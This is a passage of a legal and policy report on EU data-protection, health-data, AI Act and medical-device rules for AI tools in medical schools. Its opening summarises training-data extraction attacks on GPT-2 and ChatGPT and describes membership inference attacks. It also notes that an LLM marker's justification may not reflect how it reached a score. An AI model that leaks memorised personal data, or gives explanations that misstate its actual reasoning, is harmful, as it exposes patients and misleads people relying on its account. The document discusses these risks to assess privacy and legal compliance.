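For other models, the evidence comes from attempts to extract training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate 600,000 pieces of text and picked out the 1,800 that looked most like memorised passages. They confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data, and 32 contained contact details such as phone numbers or addresses. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. ChatGPT did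 not normally reproduce training data, so the absence of such text in ordinary use is weak evidence that a model's training data cannot be extracted.

Both studies concerned text from the web, and OpenAI has replaced both models. The evidence on clinical notes is more mixed. Eric Lehman and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an older kind of language model, on notes from an American intensive care unit and tried to recover patients' conditions from the model. Simple methods did not work, but Lehman's team warned that more sophisticated ones might. BERT fills in gaps and does not write long texts, so their result is weak evidence about chatbots. Doctors also copy paragraphs from one letter to the next, which makes memorisation more likely. A patient with twelve admissions may appear in the training data twelve times in almost the same words.

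An attacker may learn a patient's diagnosis without recovering the text of their record. In a membership inference attack, they try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a developer trained the model only on letters from an HIV clinic, a successful attack reveals that person's diagnosis.

The EDPB lists measures that can support a claim that a model is anonymous. Developers can choose sources with little personal data, filter out what they do not need, use training methods that limit memorisation, and test the model against known attacks. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. Authorities may accept less resistance in a model that only employees can reach than in one that anyone can download. Filters that block certain answers help against queries but not against someone who has the model file. Corrales Compagnucci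 points out in *Europe Tightens Data Protection Rules for AI Models* that the risk is higher with genetic data and rare diseases.

If the model is not anonymous, whoever holds it needs grounds under Articles 6 and 9 even to keep and run it, and publishing it would disclose patient data. A school that buys a model must also check its origins. If the developer trained the model unlawfully and it still contains personal data, the EDPB expects authorities to ask whether the buyer checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. If the developer has truly anonymised the model, the earlier breach should not affect later use. Schools will rarely be able to verify the anonymisation themselves, so they should ask for the test results before signing.

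A company that relies on legitimate interests for the training must name a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and show that patients' interests do not override it. The second requirement may be the hardest for a teaching tool, because the company does not need real cases if invented ones would train the model just as well.

### The European Health Data Space

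Regulation (EU) 2025/327 (European Union, 2025) created the European Health Data Space (EHDS), which includes a common system for "secondary use", meaning the use of health data for a purpose other than the one for which they were collected. Every member state must designate at least one health data access body, a public body that decides on applications and gives successful applicants access to the data.

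Article 53(1)(d) of the EHDS Regulation lists education and teaching in the health or care sectors, at vocational or higher education level, as a permitted purpose. This fills the gap in Article 9 of the GDPR. According to Recital 52, the EHDS Regulation provides the safeguards that Article 9 requires, and the applicant only has to show its own legal basis under Article 6. Member states can no longer require patients' consent for uses under this system, although they can set stricter rules for some data, such as genetic data and data from biobanks.

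The rules are less clear for building a teaching tool. Article 53(1)(e) allows the training and testing of algorithms, but only as part of scientific research that serves public health or the quality of care. *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) classifies an activity as education if its main purpose is to teach within a formal programme. It would normally treat the development of a tool as research, and it lists as borderline a project that mainly trains an existing AI system and produces little new knowledge. Fine-tuning a chatbot on discharge letters is such a project. A company would have to argue that better-trained doctors improve care, and support this with a proper study. The guidance is not binding, so access bodies in different countries may disagree.

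An applicant needs a data permit. Under Articles 67 and 68, it must describe the data, explain why it needs them, name everyone who will have access, and set out its safeguards. The access body provides anonymised data wherever these are enough. Otherwise it provides pseudonymised data, and either it or a trusted third party keeps the key. A permit can last up to ten years, and the access body may charge fees.

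Under Article 73, permit holders can access the data only through a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that logs what they do. The access body checks every download and lets out only non-personal data. Extracting personal data can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A lecturer could therefore work with records inside the system but could not take a real letter to a seminar. If 200 students were to read the records, the permit would have to name all of them. It seems that a model trained inside the system could also be taken out only if it were anonymous under the test in Opinion 28/2024.

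Article 71 lets patients opt out at any time without giving a reason, and reverse that choice later. An opt-out does not affect permits the access body has already issued. Member states may override opt-outs for some public-health purposes and for important research in the public interest, but not for teaching. Peluso Lopes (2026), in *Secondary Use of Health Data for Training Generative AI Models*, warns that opt-outs may make it harder to assemble the representative data that the AI Act requires for some systems.

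Schools cannot use the new system yet. The Regulation generally applies from 26 March 2027, but under Article 105 the chapter on secondary use applies only from 26 March 2029, and from 26 March 2031 for some data, including genetic data. Until then, schools depend on the GDPR and national law. The new system will not replace existing arrangements, so a hospital and a school that have grounds to work together directly can continue to do so after 2029.

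### Synthetic records

Synthetic records describe patients who do not exist. *Synthetic data in medicine* (2025) distinguishes three types. Fully synthetic data contain only artificial values, partially synthetic data are real records with some values replaced by invented ones, and hybrid data combine real and synthetic records.

Fully synthetic records can be simulated from rules. Synthea, an open-source program, uses public statistics and clinical guidelines to simulate people's lives from birth, including their illnesses, visits and prescriptions. It needs no patient records, so it cannot breach any patient's privacy. However, the simulated patients are only as realistic as the rules. When Junqiao Chen and colleagues tested Synthea in 2019, none of its simulated patients had a complication after a hip or knee replacement, while about 2.8% of real American patients did. A trainee who practised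 only on these simulated patients would never have to recognise such a complication.

Another way is to train a generative model on real records and let it produce new ones. This captures patterns that nobody thought to write as rules, but the model may also reproduce real patients' records. Theresa Stadler and colleagues (2022) ran privacy attacks on synthetic data from several such models and found that the data either failed to protect some of the people in the original records or lost much of their usefulness. People with unusual records were most at risk, and it was hard to predict who they would be.

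Differential privacy quantifies this trade-off. The developer adds random noise during training and, in the basic version, one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e to the power ε (epsilon), a value the developer chooses. Suppose an attacker believes there is a 50% chance that a patient's letter was in the training data. After seeing the synthetic records, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% if it is 1, and 99.3% if it is 5. A small ε gives strong protection, but the noise tends to wipe out rare diseases and unusual combinations of symptoms, which are often what a teacher wants.

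The developer also has to decide whether the guarantee covers each letter or each patient. If ε is 1 per letter, a patient with five letters is protected only at an ε of 5.

Synthetic records have no legal status of their own, so the usual test for personal data applies. *Synthetic data in medicine* concludes that fully synthetic data might not be personal data. However, a generated record that closely matches a real patient can identify them. Partially synthetic records are much more likely to be personal data because each one is based on a real person. Producing synthetic data from real records is a use of personal data, so the hospital needs legal grounds for it. The model that generates the data must also meet the test in Opinion 28/2024 before anyone can treat the model as anonymous.

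### Five hundred virtual patients

Suppose a medical school wants 500 virtual patients so that trainees can practise taking medical histories. It asks its partner hospital for 500 discharge letters, one for each virtual patient.

Having an LLM disguise each of 500 letters would still leave each virtual patient corresponding to a real one. If there is a 1% chance that somebody recognises any given patient, the school should expect five recognisable patients, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. Even at 0.1% per patient, the chance of at least one is 39%. The hospital would also need an Article 9 exception and would probably have to write to many former patients.

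Discharge letters are also a poor source for this purpose because they record what the doctors concluded. The trainee needs to hear the patient's account before anybody knows the diagnosis, including how she describes the pain, what worries her and what she leaves out. The LLM would have to invent most of that even if it had the letters.

Fine-tuning a model on the letters would be worse. General models can already describe how common diseases present, so the gain would be small. With only 500 letters, training would probably repeat each one several times, which makes memorisation more likely. The school could then be responsible for a model that is itself personal data.

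The school would do better to start with statistics. Its teachers could list 100 conditions and ask for five patients with each. Instead of letters, the hospital could then give the school a table of how many patients it has treated for each condition, by sex and by eight age bands, which makes 1,600 cells. If the table covered only 500 letters, most cells would be empty and many of the rest would contain a single person. If it covered three years of admissions, say 90,000, the average cell would contain 56. The hospital could leave out every cell below ten and check that nobody could work out the missing numbers from the totals. Hospitals already count admissions by diagnosis for payment and planning, and the GDPR presumes that using records for statistics is compatible with collecting them for care.

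For each condition, the school would take ages and sexes from the table. Teachers would add symptoms, medicines and home circumstances from guidelines and their own experience, and an LLM would draft the patient's story and way of talking. For conditions too rare to appear in the table, the teachers would choose the ages too. A clinician should check every case. At 20 minutes each, the checking would take 167 hours, or about four and a half weeks of full-time work.

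The result may be too tidy, because real patients bring medicine lists that contradict each other and stories that change halfway through. If the teachers cannot supply enough of this from memory, the school could apply from 26 March 2029 for a permit to study pseudonymised letters in the secure environment and take out only invented cases. It would have to explain why anonymised data were not enough. The access body has three months to decide, the hospital has three months to hand over the letters, and the access body normally has another two to make them available. That makes eight months, or fourteen if both use their extensions.

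A few of the 500 virtual patients may need a real story, such as someone's account of living with a rare disease. For those, the school should ask the person's permission, show them the finished virtual patient before any trainee uses it, and keep it separate from the others so that the school can delete it if the person changes their mind.

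## What does a school owe students whose work AI records, marks or monitors?

When trainees practise on virtual patients, the school collects records about the trainees too. If 200 trainees each hold thirty ten-minute conversations in a year, the school collects transcripts of 1,000 hours of conversation. A transcript shows what a trainee forgot to ask, how she reacted when the patient cried, and how many attempts she needed. If she speaks instead of typing, the tool may also store her voice. Marking software adds scores and comments. A reflective account can reveal her grief, religion or illness.

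Students' recordings, marks and monitoring data are all personal data. In 2017, in a case brought by Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam, the EU Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. A medical trainee can therefore ask for a copy of her transcripts, her scores and any comments that an AI wrote about her. She can have the record corrected if the school mixed up two scripts, but she cannot use the GDPR to correct her wrong answers.

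### The school's legal ground

The legal grounds for using students' data are mostly the same as for patient records. A public school can rely on its task in the public interest, and a private school on its legitimate interest. A private school can also rely on its contract with the student. Each ground covers only the data the school needs. The school needs the recording of a final exam at least until the deadline for appeals has passed, but would struggle to justify keeping every practice conversation until graduation.

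Consent is usually the wrong legal ground for processing trainees' data, though some schools prefer it. A trainee who needs the school's signature to become a doctor is in a poor position to refuse. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after one of its schools used facial recognition to register the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had asked for consent, but the authority found that the pupils depended on the school too much to give it freely.

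Consent can still be valid when students can refuse without being disadvantaged. Under the EDPB's guidance on consent, a public school may ask students for permission to print their photographs in a magazine. A medical school could likewise ask a trainee whether next year's class may watch her recorded consultation. It could also ask trainees to consent to an optional AI tool, provided that those who refuse can practise with an actor or a fellow student instead and lose no marks.

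Reflective writing needs more care. If a trainee writes about her depression, the school holds special-category data and also needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The same can be true when software infers her depression from what she wrote, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal sensitive information get the same protection. For most schools, the simplest answer is to keep reflective accounts out of AI tools.

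The school should also decide before launch whether graders can ever see practice data. A trainee who suspects that the exam board reads her practice conversations will try to impress the board instead of experimenting. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a school that told her it collects transcripts to help her learn cannot simply reuse them to judge whether she is fit to practise. It is harder to decide what should happen when a trainee tells a virtual patient that he wants to die, or that he has hurt a real patient. The school has to settle in advance who would see such a message, and tell trainees.

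### Decisions made by a machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Guidance endorsed by the EDPB gives university admission as an example of a significant decision. Failing a final clinical exam can delay a trainee's licence by months, so a decision to fail a trainee clearly qualifies, while the mark on a weekly quiz that doesn't count towards a grade does not.

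Three exceptions allow a school to use a machine-only decision: if a contract with the student requires it, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the student explicitly consents. The contract exception is weak because teachers can mark exams themselves, and consent has the problems just described. That leaves national law, and a school should check whether its country has a law that authorises such decisions.

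An AI's mark could count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the exam board nearly always adopts it. The reasoning comes from a 2023 Court of Justice judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated the probability that people would repay their loans. Banks decided whether to lend, but the Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The judgment weakens the argument most schools will make, that Article 22 does not apply to them because a teacher signs off every mark.

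If 300 trainees each record a ten-minute consultation, an examiner needs 50 hours to watch them all. If the school gives her one eight-hour day to "confirm" the AI's marks, she has 96 seconds per trainee, which is only long enough to read a score. It would be hard to call that a human decision. If she changed none of the marks, that would not settle whether she had judged the consultations herself, because a good tool would be right most of the time. Better evidence would be that she marked each consultation before seeing the AI's score.

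Article 22 applies to passes as well as fails, because a pass in a final exam also has legal effects, so a school can't have a person watch only the fails to save time. Wrongly awarded passes also matter to patients, and no trainee will complain about one. The safest design keeps a human examiner for every consultation and uses the AI as a second marker, with another person watching the recording when the two disagree. A school that now pays two examiners per trainee would still save a good deal.

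The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that this means explaining, in a way the person can understand, which procedure and principles were actually applied to their data. This is difficult when an LLM does the marking, because it can write a fluent justification for any score, and that justification may not reflect how it arrived at the score. A mark is easier to explain if the tool scores separate items that a person can check against the recording, such as whether the trainee asked about allergies.

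In November 2025 the Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as part of its changes to the GDPR. The existing wording still applies.

### The ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This limits the software medical schools can use to assess how trainees speak to patients, whatever safeguards the schools adopt.

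The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban on inferring emotions as covering only inferences from biometric data. Under the AI Act, this data includes facial expressions, voice, gestures and typing rhythm, whether or not they identify anyone. The guidelines interpret "emotions" broadly, to include intentions. Calling an emotion an attitude doesn't avoid the ban, so a system that detects an "angry attitude" from someone's face or voice is still covered.

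Emotion recognition is banned in education partly because the science behind it is weak, as people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. In *Teaching without emotions*, a commentary on the ban, Kupiec argues that the more important reason is the power institutions hold over learners, who can hardly contest a claim about their inner state. He concludes that even a perfectly accurate system should remain banned. His argument will matter when a supplier claims that its software has solved the accuracy problem.

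Whether the ban covers empathy scoring depends largely on what the software analyses. An LLM that reads a typed conversation and reports that the trainee ignored the patient's fear works from text, which both the Commission and Kupiec place outside the ban. A tool that analyses the trainee's voice and reports that she sounded cold or nervous works from biometric data. A tool that turns speech into text and then scores the words also seems to fall outside the ban, but some newer voice models process the sound directly, so the school should ask the supplier which kind it is buying.

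Software may also count things without interpreting them. The Commission treats software as recognising emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only detects that she is smiling. A tool could therefore show a trainee that she interrupted the patient six times and spoke for 70% of the consultation, and leave her and her teacher to decide what that means.

The Commission does accept emotion recognition for learning in a role-play, for instance when training actors or teachers, if the results cannot affect anybody's evaluation or certification. A medical trainee practising communication with a virtual patient is in much the same position. Kupiec warns that the boundary between practice and evaluation becomes unclear when an institution is likely to reuse practice results. A school that wants to rely on this concession should show the results only to the trainee, not to a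 tutor who will later grade her, and delete them afterwards.

Even then, the tool is regulated. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses, the Act does not ban all emotion recognition, but the European Commission treats the lawful uses as high-risk, and Article 50(3) requires the school to tell trainees that the system is in use. Text-based feedback avoids most of these restrictions, but a transcript will not show whether a trainee who types "I'm so sorry to hear that" means it. A human teacher or actor may judge a trainee's tone, because the ban covers only AI systems.

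On a ward, the ban on emotion recognition also protects trainees as workers, because the Commission interprets "workplace" to include trainees and volunteers. It does not protect patients in the same way. The Commission allows a call centre to track its customers' anger, and a shop to track its customers' emotions if it does not track its employees'. A hospital tool that detects distress in a patient's voice would therefore have to exclude the trainee's voice, which is difficult when both are speaking in a small room.

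The exceptions are narrow. In the Commission's view, "medical reasons" covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, such as helping a student with autism, but not detecting burnout or depression among students. Medical schools have good reason to worry about burnout, but they will have to ask trainees how they are rather than infer it from camera footage. Scanning trainees' reflective accounts for signs of depression would fall outside the ban because it uses text, but it would produce health data and so raise the difficulties of Article 9 of the GDPR.

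According to Eduverse, the maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether and to what extent its public bodies, including public universities, can be fined.

### Which education tools are high-risk?

Annex III of the AI Act lists four uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding on admission or assigning people to programmes, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education someone will receive or be able to access, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

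Their boundaries are the subject of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the compliance company Secure Privacy reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by early December. The general part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

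For the second use, the Commission mainly distinguishes between summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, and formative assessment, which helps students improve along the way. The Commission treats only systems that feed into a summative assessment as high-risk, such as software that proposes exam grades or marks coursework counting towards the final result. This excludes AI tutors that adapt their questions to the trainee's level. It also excludes apps that students choose to use on their own, unless the app leads to a credential that public authorities recognise.

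A tool can become high-risk without any change to its software. The Commission describes a learning assistant that writes a report on each student at the end of a unit, with grades, strengths and weaknesses. Its purpose is formative, but it becomes high-risk because the teacher also uses the reports when deciding on final grades. The same could easily happen with a virtual patient that gives a score at the end of each conversation, if a teacher used those scores in final grading.

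The draft may also exempt too much. Annex III covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", which seems to describe an adaptive tutor. The Commission lists recommending remedial modules among the purposes of such evaluation, but excludes adaptive tutors a few paragraphs later. A court could well apply Annex III as written and classify adaptive tutors as high-risk. Schools that buy one now should ask the supplier whether it could meet the high-risk requirements if it had to.

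A tool that recommends which students are ready to move from simulation to the wards is probably high-risk even if it gives no grade, because it advises on their progression to the next stage of training. The Commission reasons that a bad system could misclassify students and harm their long-term prospects, although teachers remain free to override it.

For monitoring, the draft covers only supervised tests. Plagiarism checks on submitted essays fall outside it, and by the same logic so does software that claims to detect AI-written text. This is odd, because a false accusation over an essay can do a student as much damage as one over an exam. Students accused over essays would have to rely on the GDPR, including its requirement that personal data be accurate.

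The emotion ban also covers some exam monitoring. The European Commission allows software to track a candidate's gaze during an online exam because this infers no emotion, but software that also detects anxiety falls under the ban. Kupiec would extend the ban to software that assigns the candidate an intention, such as a likely intent to look off-screen. The Commission's own inclusion of intentions supports him. On this view, a supplier may report that a candidate looked away 14 times but should not report that she was probably trying to cheat.

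#### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they do not materially influence a decision. Such systems perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of an activity a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The Commission's examples include a tool that checks an exam paper for ambiguous wording, a calculator that averages teachers' marks, and software that flags sudden changes in an examiner's marking.

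The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so such a system stays high-risk even if its task is minor. Profiling means automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance or behaviour. The Commission expects education systems on the list to do this often, because they analyse or predict something about a student's path. A supplier of marking software is therefore unlikely to avoid the high-risk category by pointing out that a teacher makes the final decision. The law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) likewise concludes from the draft as a whole that human involvement does not by itself take a system off the list.

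One of the Commission's examples seems to conflict with this. A human supervisor suspects a candidate of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm it from the candidate's keystrokes and mouse movements. The Commission exempts the system because it improves a completed human activity. But judging a student's honesty from her typing looks like a clear case of profiling, and a supervisor who receives a report "consistent with cheating" is likely to pursue the matter. The Commission may drop this example from the final version.

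Suppliers that rely on the exemption must still document their reasoning before they sell the system, and must register it in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, shortened the registration form but kept both duties. Authorities can ask to see the assessment, and so can a school.

#### Using a general chatbot to mark

Some teachers will mark with whatever chatbot they already have. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Commission considers that a general-purpose system may count as intended for high-risk uses if its provider has not clearly excluded them, and broad disclaimers are not enough. If the provider has clearly excluded them, responsibility passes to the school, because under Article 25 of the Act an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The school would then have all the duties of a software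 company, including technical documentation for a model it did not build, and the chatbot company would have no duty to help. A single lecturer marking scripts with a free account could therefore create obligations that the university is unable to meet.

The table sorts five common tools according to the draft guidelines.

| Tool | Class under the AI Act | What would change that | What already applies |
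|---|---|---|---|
| Private tutor that the trainee chooses | Not high-risk | A recognised certificate, or reports that teachers use for grades | The supplier must make clear that it is an AI |
| Ungraded virtual patient | Not high-risk | Scores that count towards a grade or decide who may start placements | GDPR duties for transcripts; no inferring of emotions from voice or face, except for practice |
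| Marker of a clinical exam | High-risk, even if an examiner confirms the marks | A tool that only adds up examiners' marks is exempt | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Exam monitoring | High-risk | A tool that only checks identity is exempt; one that detects anxiety is banned | GDPR duties for video and typing data; the emotion ban |
| Admissions screening | High-risk if it rates or ranks applicants | A chatbot that only answers applicants' questions is outside the list | Article 22 of the GDPR |

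Qualified doctors in specialist training are employees as well as trainees. A hospital system that monitors or evaluates their performance may be high-risk under the separate entry for employment, even if no school is involved.

### What a school must do with a high-risk tool

The heavier duties fall on the provider, which has to test the system, document it, manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. The school is normally the deployer. Its duties come mainly from Article 26, and they will matter to anyone planning an AI-marked exam:

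- It must follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions limit a marking tool to English, the school cannot use it for consultations in Dutch.
- It must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. An examiner who needs the dean's permission to overrule the software does not have the authority.
- Where it controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose.
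- It must monitor the system, stop using it if it appears to present a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- It must tell trainees and applicants that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

Public authorities must also register their use of the system, and they may not use it if the provider has not entered it in the EU database (Article 26, as published by Springlex, 2024). If a tool monitors trainees who are employees, the hospital must inform them and their representatives before using it.

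Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. This duty, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), applies to bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services. It covers public universities and probably many private medical schools, since the Act's recitals name education as an example of a public service.

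The assessment has six parts. For an AI that marks a final clinical exam, a school would describe how the exam board uses the marks, when and how often the exam takes place, and who is affected, including trainees and their future patients. It would then set out the specific risks. For example, software that transcribes speech may be less accurate for people with a strong accent or a stammer, so the school would have to test for marking bias before relying on the result. It would also describe its human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how trainees can complain. The school must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

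Much of the fundamental rights assessment overlaps with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk assessment that the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of personal data. Systematic scoring or monitoring of students will usually need a DPIA already, and the European Union now lets deployers refer to it, or copy parts of it, in the fundamental rights assessment. A DPIA will rarely cover everything, though, since it deals with personal data and a trainee who fails because of a bad mark also loses a chance at a profession.

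The Eduverse copy of the amended Act also lists rights that trainees can use themselves, to complain to a market surveillance authority and to get an explanation of individual decisions that rely on a system from the high-risk list. The explanation has to cover the AI's role in the decision. Trainees have this right even when an examiner took part in the decision, a situation that Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover.

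### What applies when

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions in education and at work |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties: people must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI, and deployers must disclose emotion recognition and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers of generative systems already on the market before August must mark their output as AI-generated |
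| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in education and employment, including the fundamental rights impact assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The transparency duties are light for most schools. A virtual patient that everyone knows is software needs no extra label, but a school that generates a video of a patient who looks like a real person would have to disclose that it is artificial. The Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*), thirteen days before the rules took effect.

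The last date in the table leaves a large gap. Under Article 111, as amended, the high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. According to the European Union's recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit is sold. A supplier that launches marking software in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but tools meant only for private schools have no such deadline. How much this matters will depend on what counts as a significant change. Companies that build on LLMs often replace the underlying model, and a new model that gives different marks ought to count as one.

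### Was the delay justified?

The amendment postponed the rules for education by sixteen months from their original date of 2 August 2026. The official reason is that several countries were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and that the technical standards, which providers can follow to be presumed compliant with the Act, were not ready. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked in 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

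The Commission was also late with its guidelines on high-risk systems, which were due on 2 February 2026. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) reports that this delay helped speed the amendment through. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. Companies would have had trouble preparing for rules that nobody had explained, but the Commission's own slowness also became an argument for relaxing those rules.

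Critics disagree about what is wrong with the changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) objects that they are "more cosmetic than real". She thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has gained time without fixing this. The EDPB and the EDPS, in their joint opinion of January 2026, were instead concerned about how postponing the core rules would affect people's rights while AI was developing so quickly.

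For trainees, the second worry is more pressing, though the delay harms them less than it first appears because the emotion ban, Article 22 and the DPIA already protect them from the worst uses. Until the end of 2027, however, the Act will not require providers to document tests of a marking tool, keep records of how it works, or enter it in a public database. Even after that, no outside body will have to check an education tool before it goes on sale, because the Act lets providers assess their own compliance. A school cannot produce the provider's documents itself, but it can demand them. If it signs a three-year contract for marking software in early 2027, more than two of those years will fall after the rules begin to apply. The contract should therefore oblige the supplier to meet the high-risk requirements by 2 December 2027, even if the transitional rules would excuse it, and let the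 school leave without penalty if the supplier fails.

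## When does a teaching tool count as a medical device?

Tools that help to treat patients come under the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR). Most software that supports clinical decisions then needs approval from a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a national authority. The AI Act's education list covers tools used to evaluate trainees, and the makers of these tools may assess their own compliance. An LLM can fall under either set of rules, both or neither.

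### What the maker intends

Whether software is a medical device depends on whether its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Under Article 2 of the MDR, the evidence of that intention is the manufacturer's label, instructions for use, advertising and clinical evaluation. The article does not mention how buyers use the product.

BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold a system that recorded brain activity and said it was not for medical use. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that it was a medical device anyway. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that such a product is a device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. In 2017 the Court held that prescribing software with a medical purpose is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses, even though the software does not act on the body. Both rulings concern the directive that the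 MDR replaced, but the MDR still relies on the manufacturer's intention.

Most manufacturers work from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), usually called MDCG 2019-11. The group consists of representatives of all the member states, and its guidance is not legally binding. In *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, Sobande (2025) found no substantive changes in the revision the group published in June 2025, but welcomed several clarifications, including one on AI.

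The European Commission's *Decision steps to assist qualification of Medical Device Software (MDSW)* presents the test as a flowchart, in which two questions matter most for teaching tools. The first is whether the software does more than store, archive, transmit or simply search data. If it does, the second is whether it does this for the benefit of individual patients. An LLM that composes an answer does more than search, so the second question usually decides whether it is a device. The Coordination Group's examples of software that does not serve individual patients include medical atlases, scientific literature and generic treatment pathways. The group also notes that the risk of harm does not determine whether software is a device.

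### One model in three settings

A company might sell medical schools an LLM tutor with the slogan "Pass your finals". On Monday, a trainee asks it an exam question about antibiotics for pneumonia. On Tuesday, she works through a case the tutor has made up, about a 71-year-old woman with fever, confusion and poor kidney function. On Wednesday, a real 71-year-old woman arrives on the ward with the same problems, and the trainee enters the findings and asks what to prescribe. The tutor may give her the same answer it gave on Tuesday, word for word.

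The tutor is not a medical device on any of the three days, because the company has offered it only for study. But on Wednesday, the GDPR and professional secrecy apply to what the trainee types, and a wrong answer could harm someone.

Now the company adds a sentence to its website: "Take it on your ward round, enter your patient's findings and see the likely diagnoses." The software has not changed, but the company is now selling a medical device. It needs a clinical evaluation, a system for following up problems after sale, and a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), an explainer for software companies, concludes that whether software counts as a medical device depends almost entirely on what the company claims rather than on how the software works.

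| What the trainee does | Maker offers the tool only for study | Maker also offers it for advice on patients | What other law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks an exam question | Not a device | Device, unless the study part is a separate module | GDPR for the trainee's own data |
| Discusses an invented case | Not a device | Device, unless the study part is a separate module | GDPR for the trainee's own data |
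| Asks about the patient in front of her | Not a device | Device | GDPR and professional secrecy for the patient's details |

The Coordination Group lets a manufacturer divide a product into modules with and without a medical purpose. Only the medical modules then have to meet the device rules, but the manufacturer must define the boundary between the medical and non-medical modules.

### Rule 11 and the four risk classes

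The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers of ordinary class I software declare their own compliance, while software in the higher classes needs a notified body. Rule 11, in Annex VIII of the MDR, sets the class for software:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa.
- It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
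- Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

Read literally, this would put much software in class III, because many medical decisions can lead to death. The Coordination Group therefore also considers how much the decision depends on the software's output.

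| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives the next step in care | Software only informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Every cell in the table is at least class IIa, so software that supports clinical decisions will nearly always need a notified body. In 2024 a higher regional court in Hamburg applied Rule 11 to an app that sent patients' skin photographs and answers to a dermatologist. The court put the app in at least class IIa, even though the dermatologist made the diagnosis.

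If several classes could apply, the strictest one does. The company that invited trainees to use its tutor on ward rounds has not limited which patients the tool is for, so it covers people with sepsis or a stroke. Since the company also promises likely diagnoses, the tool could well be in class III. If the company limited the advice to mild rashes, the tool would probably be in class IIa.

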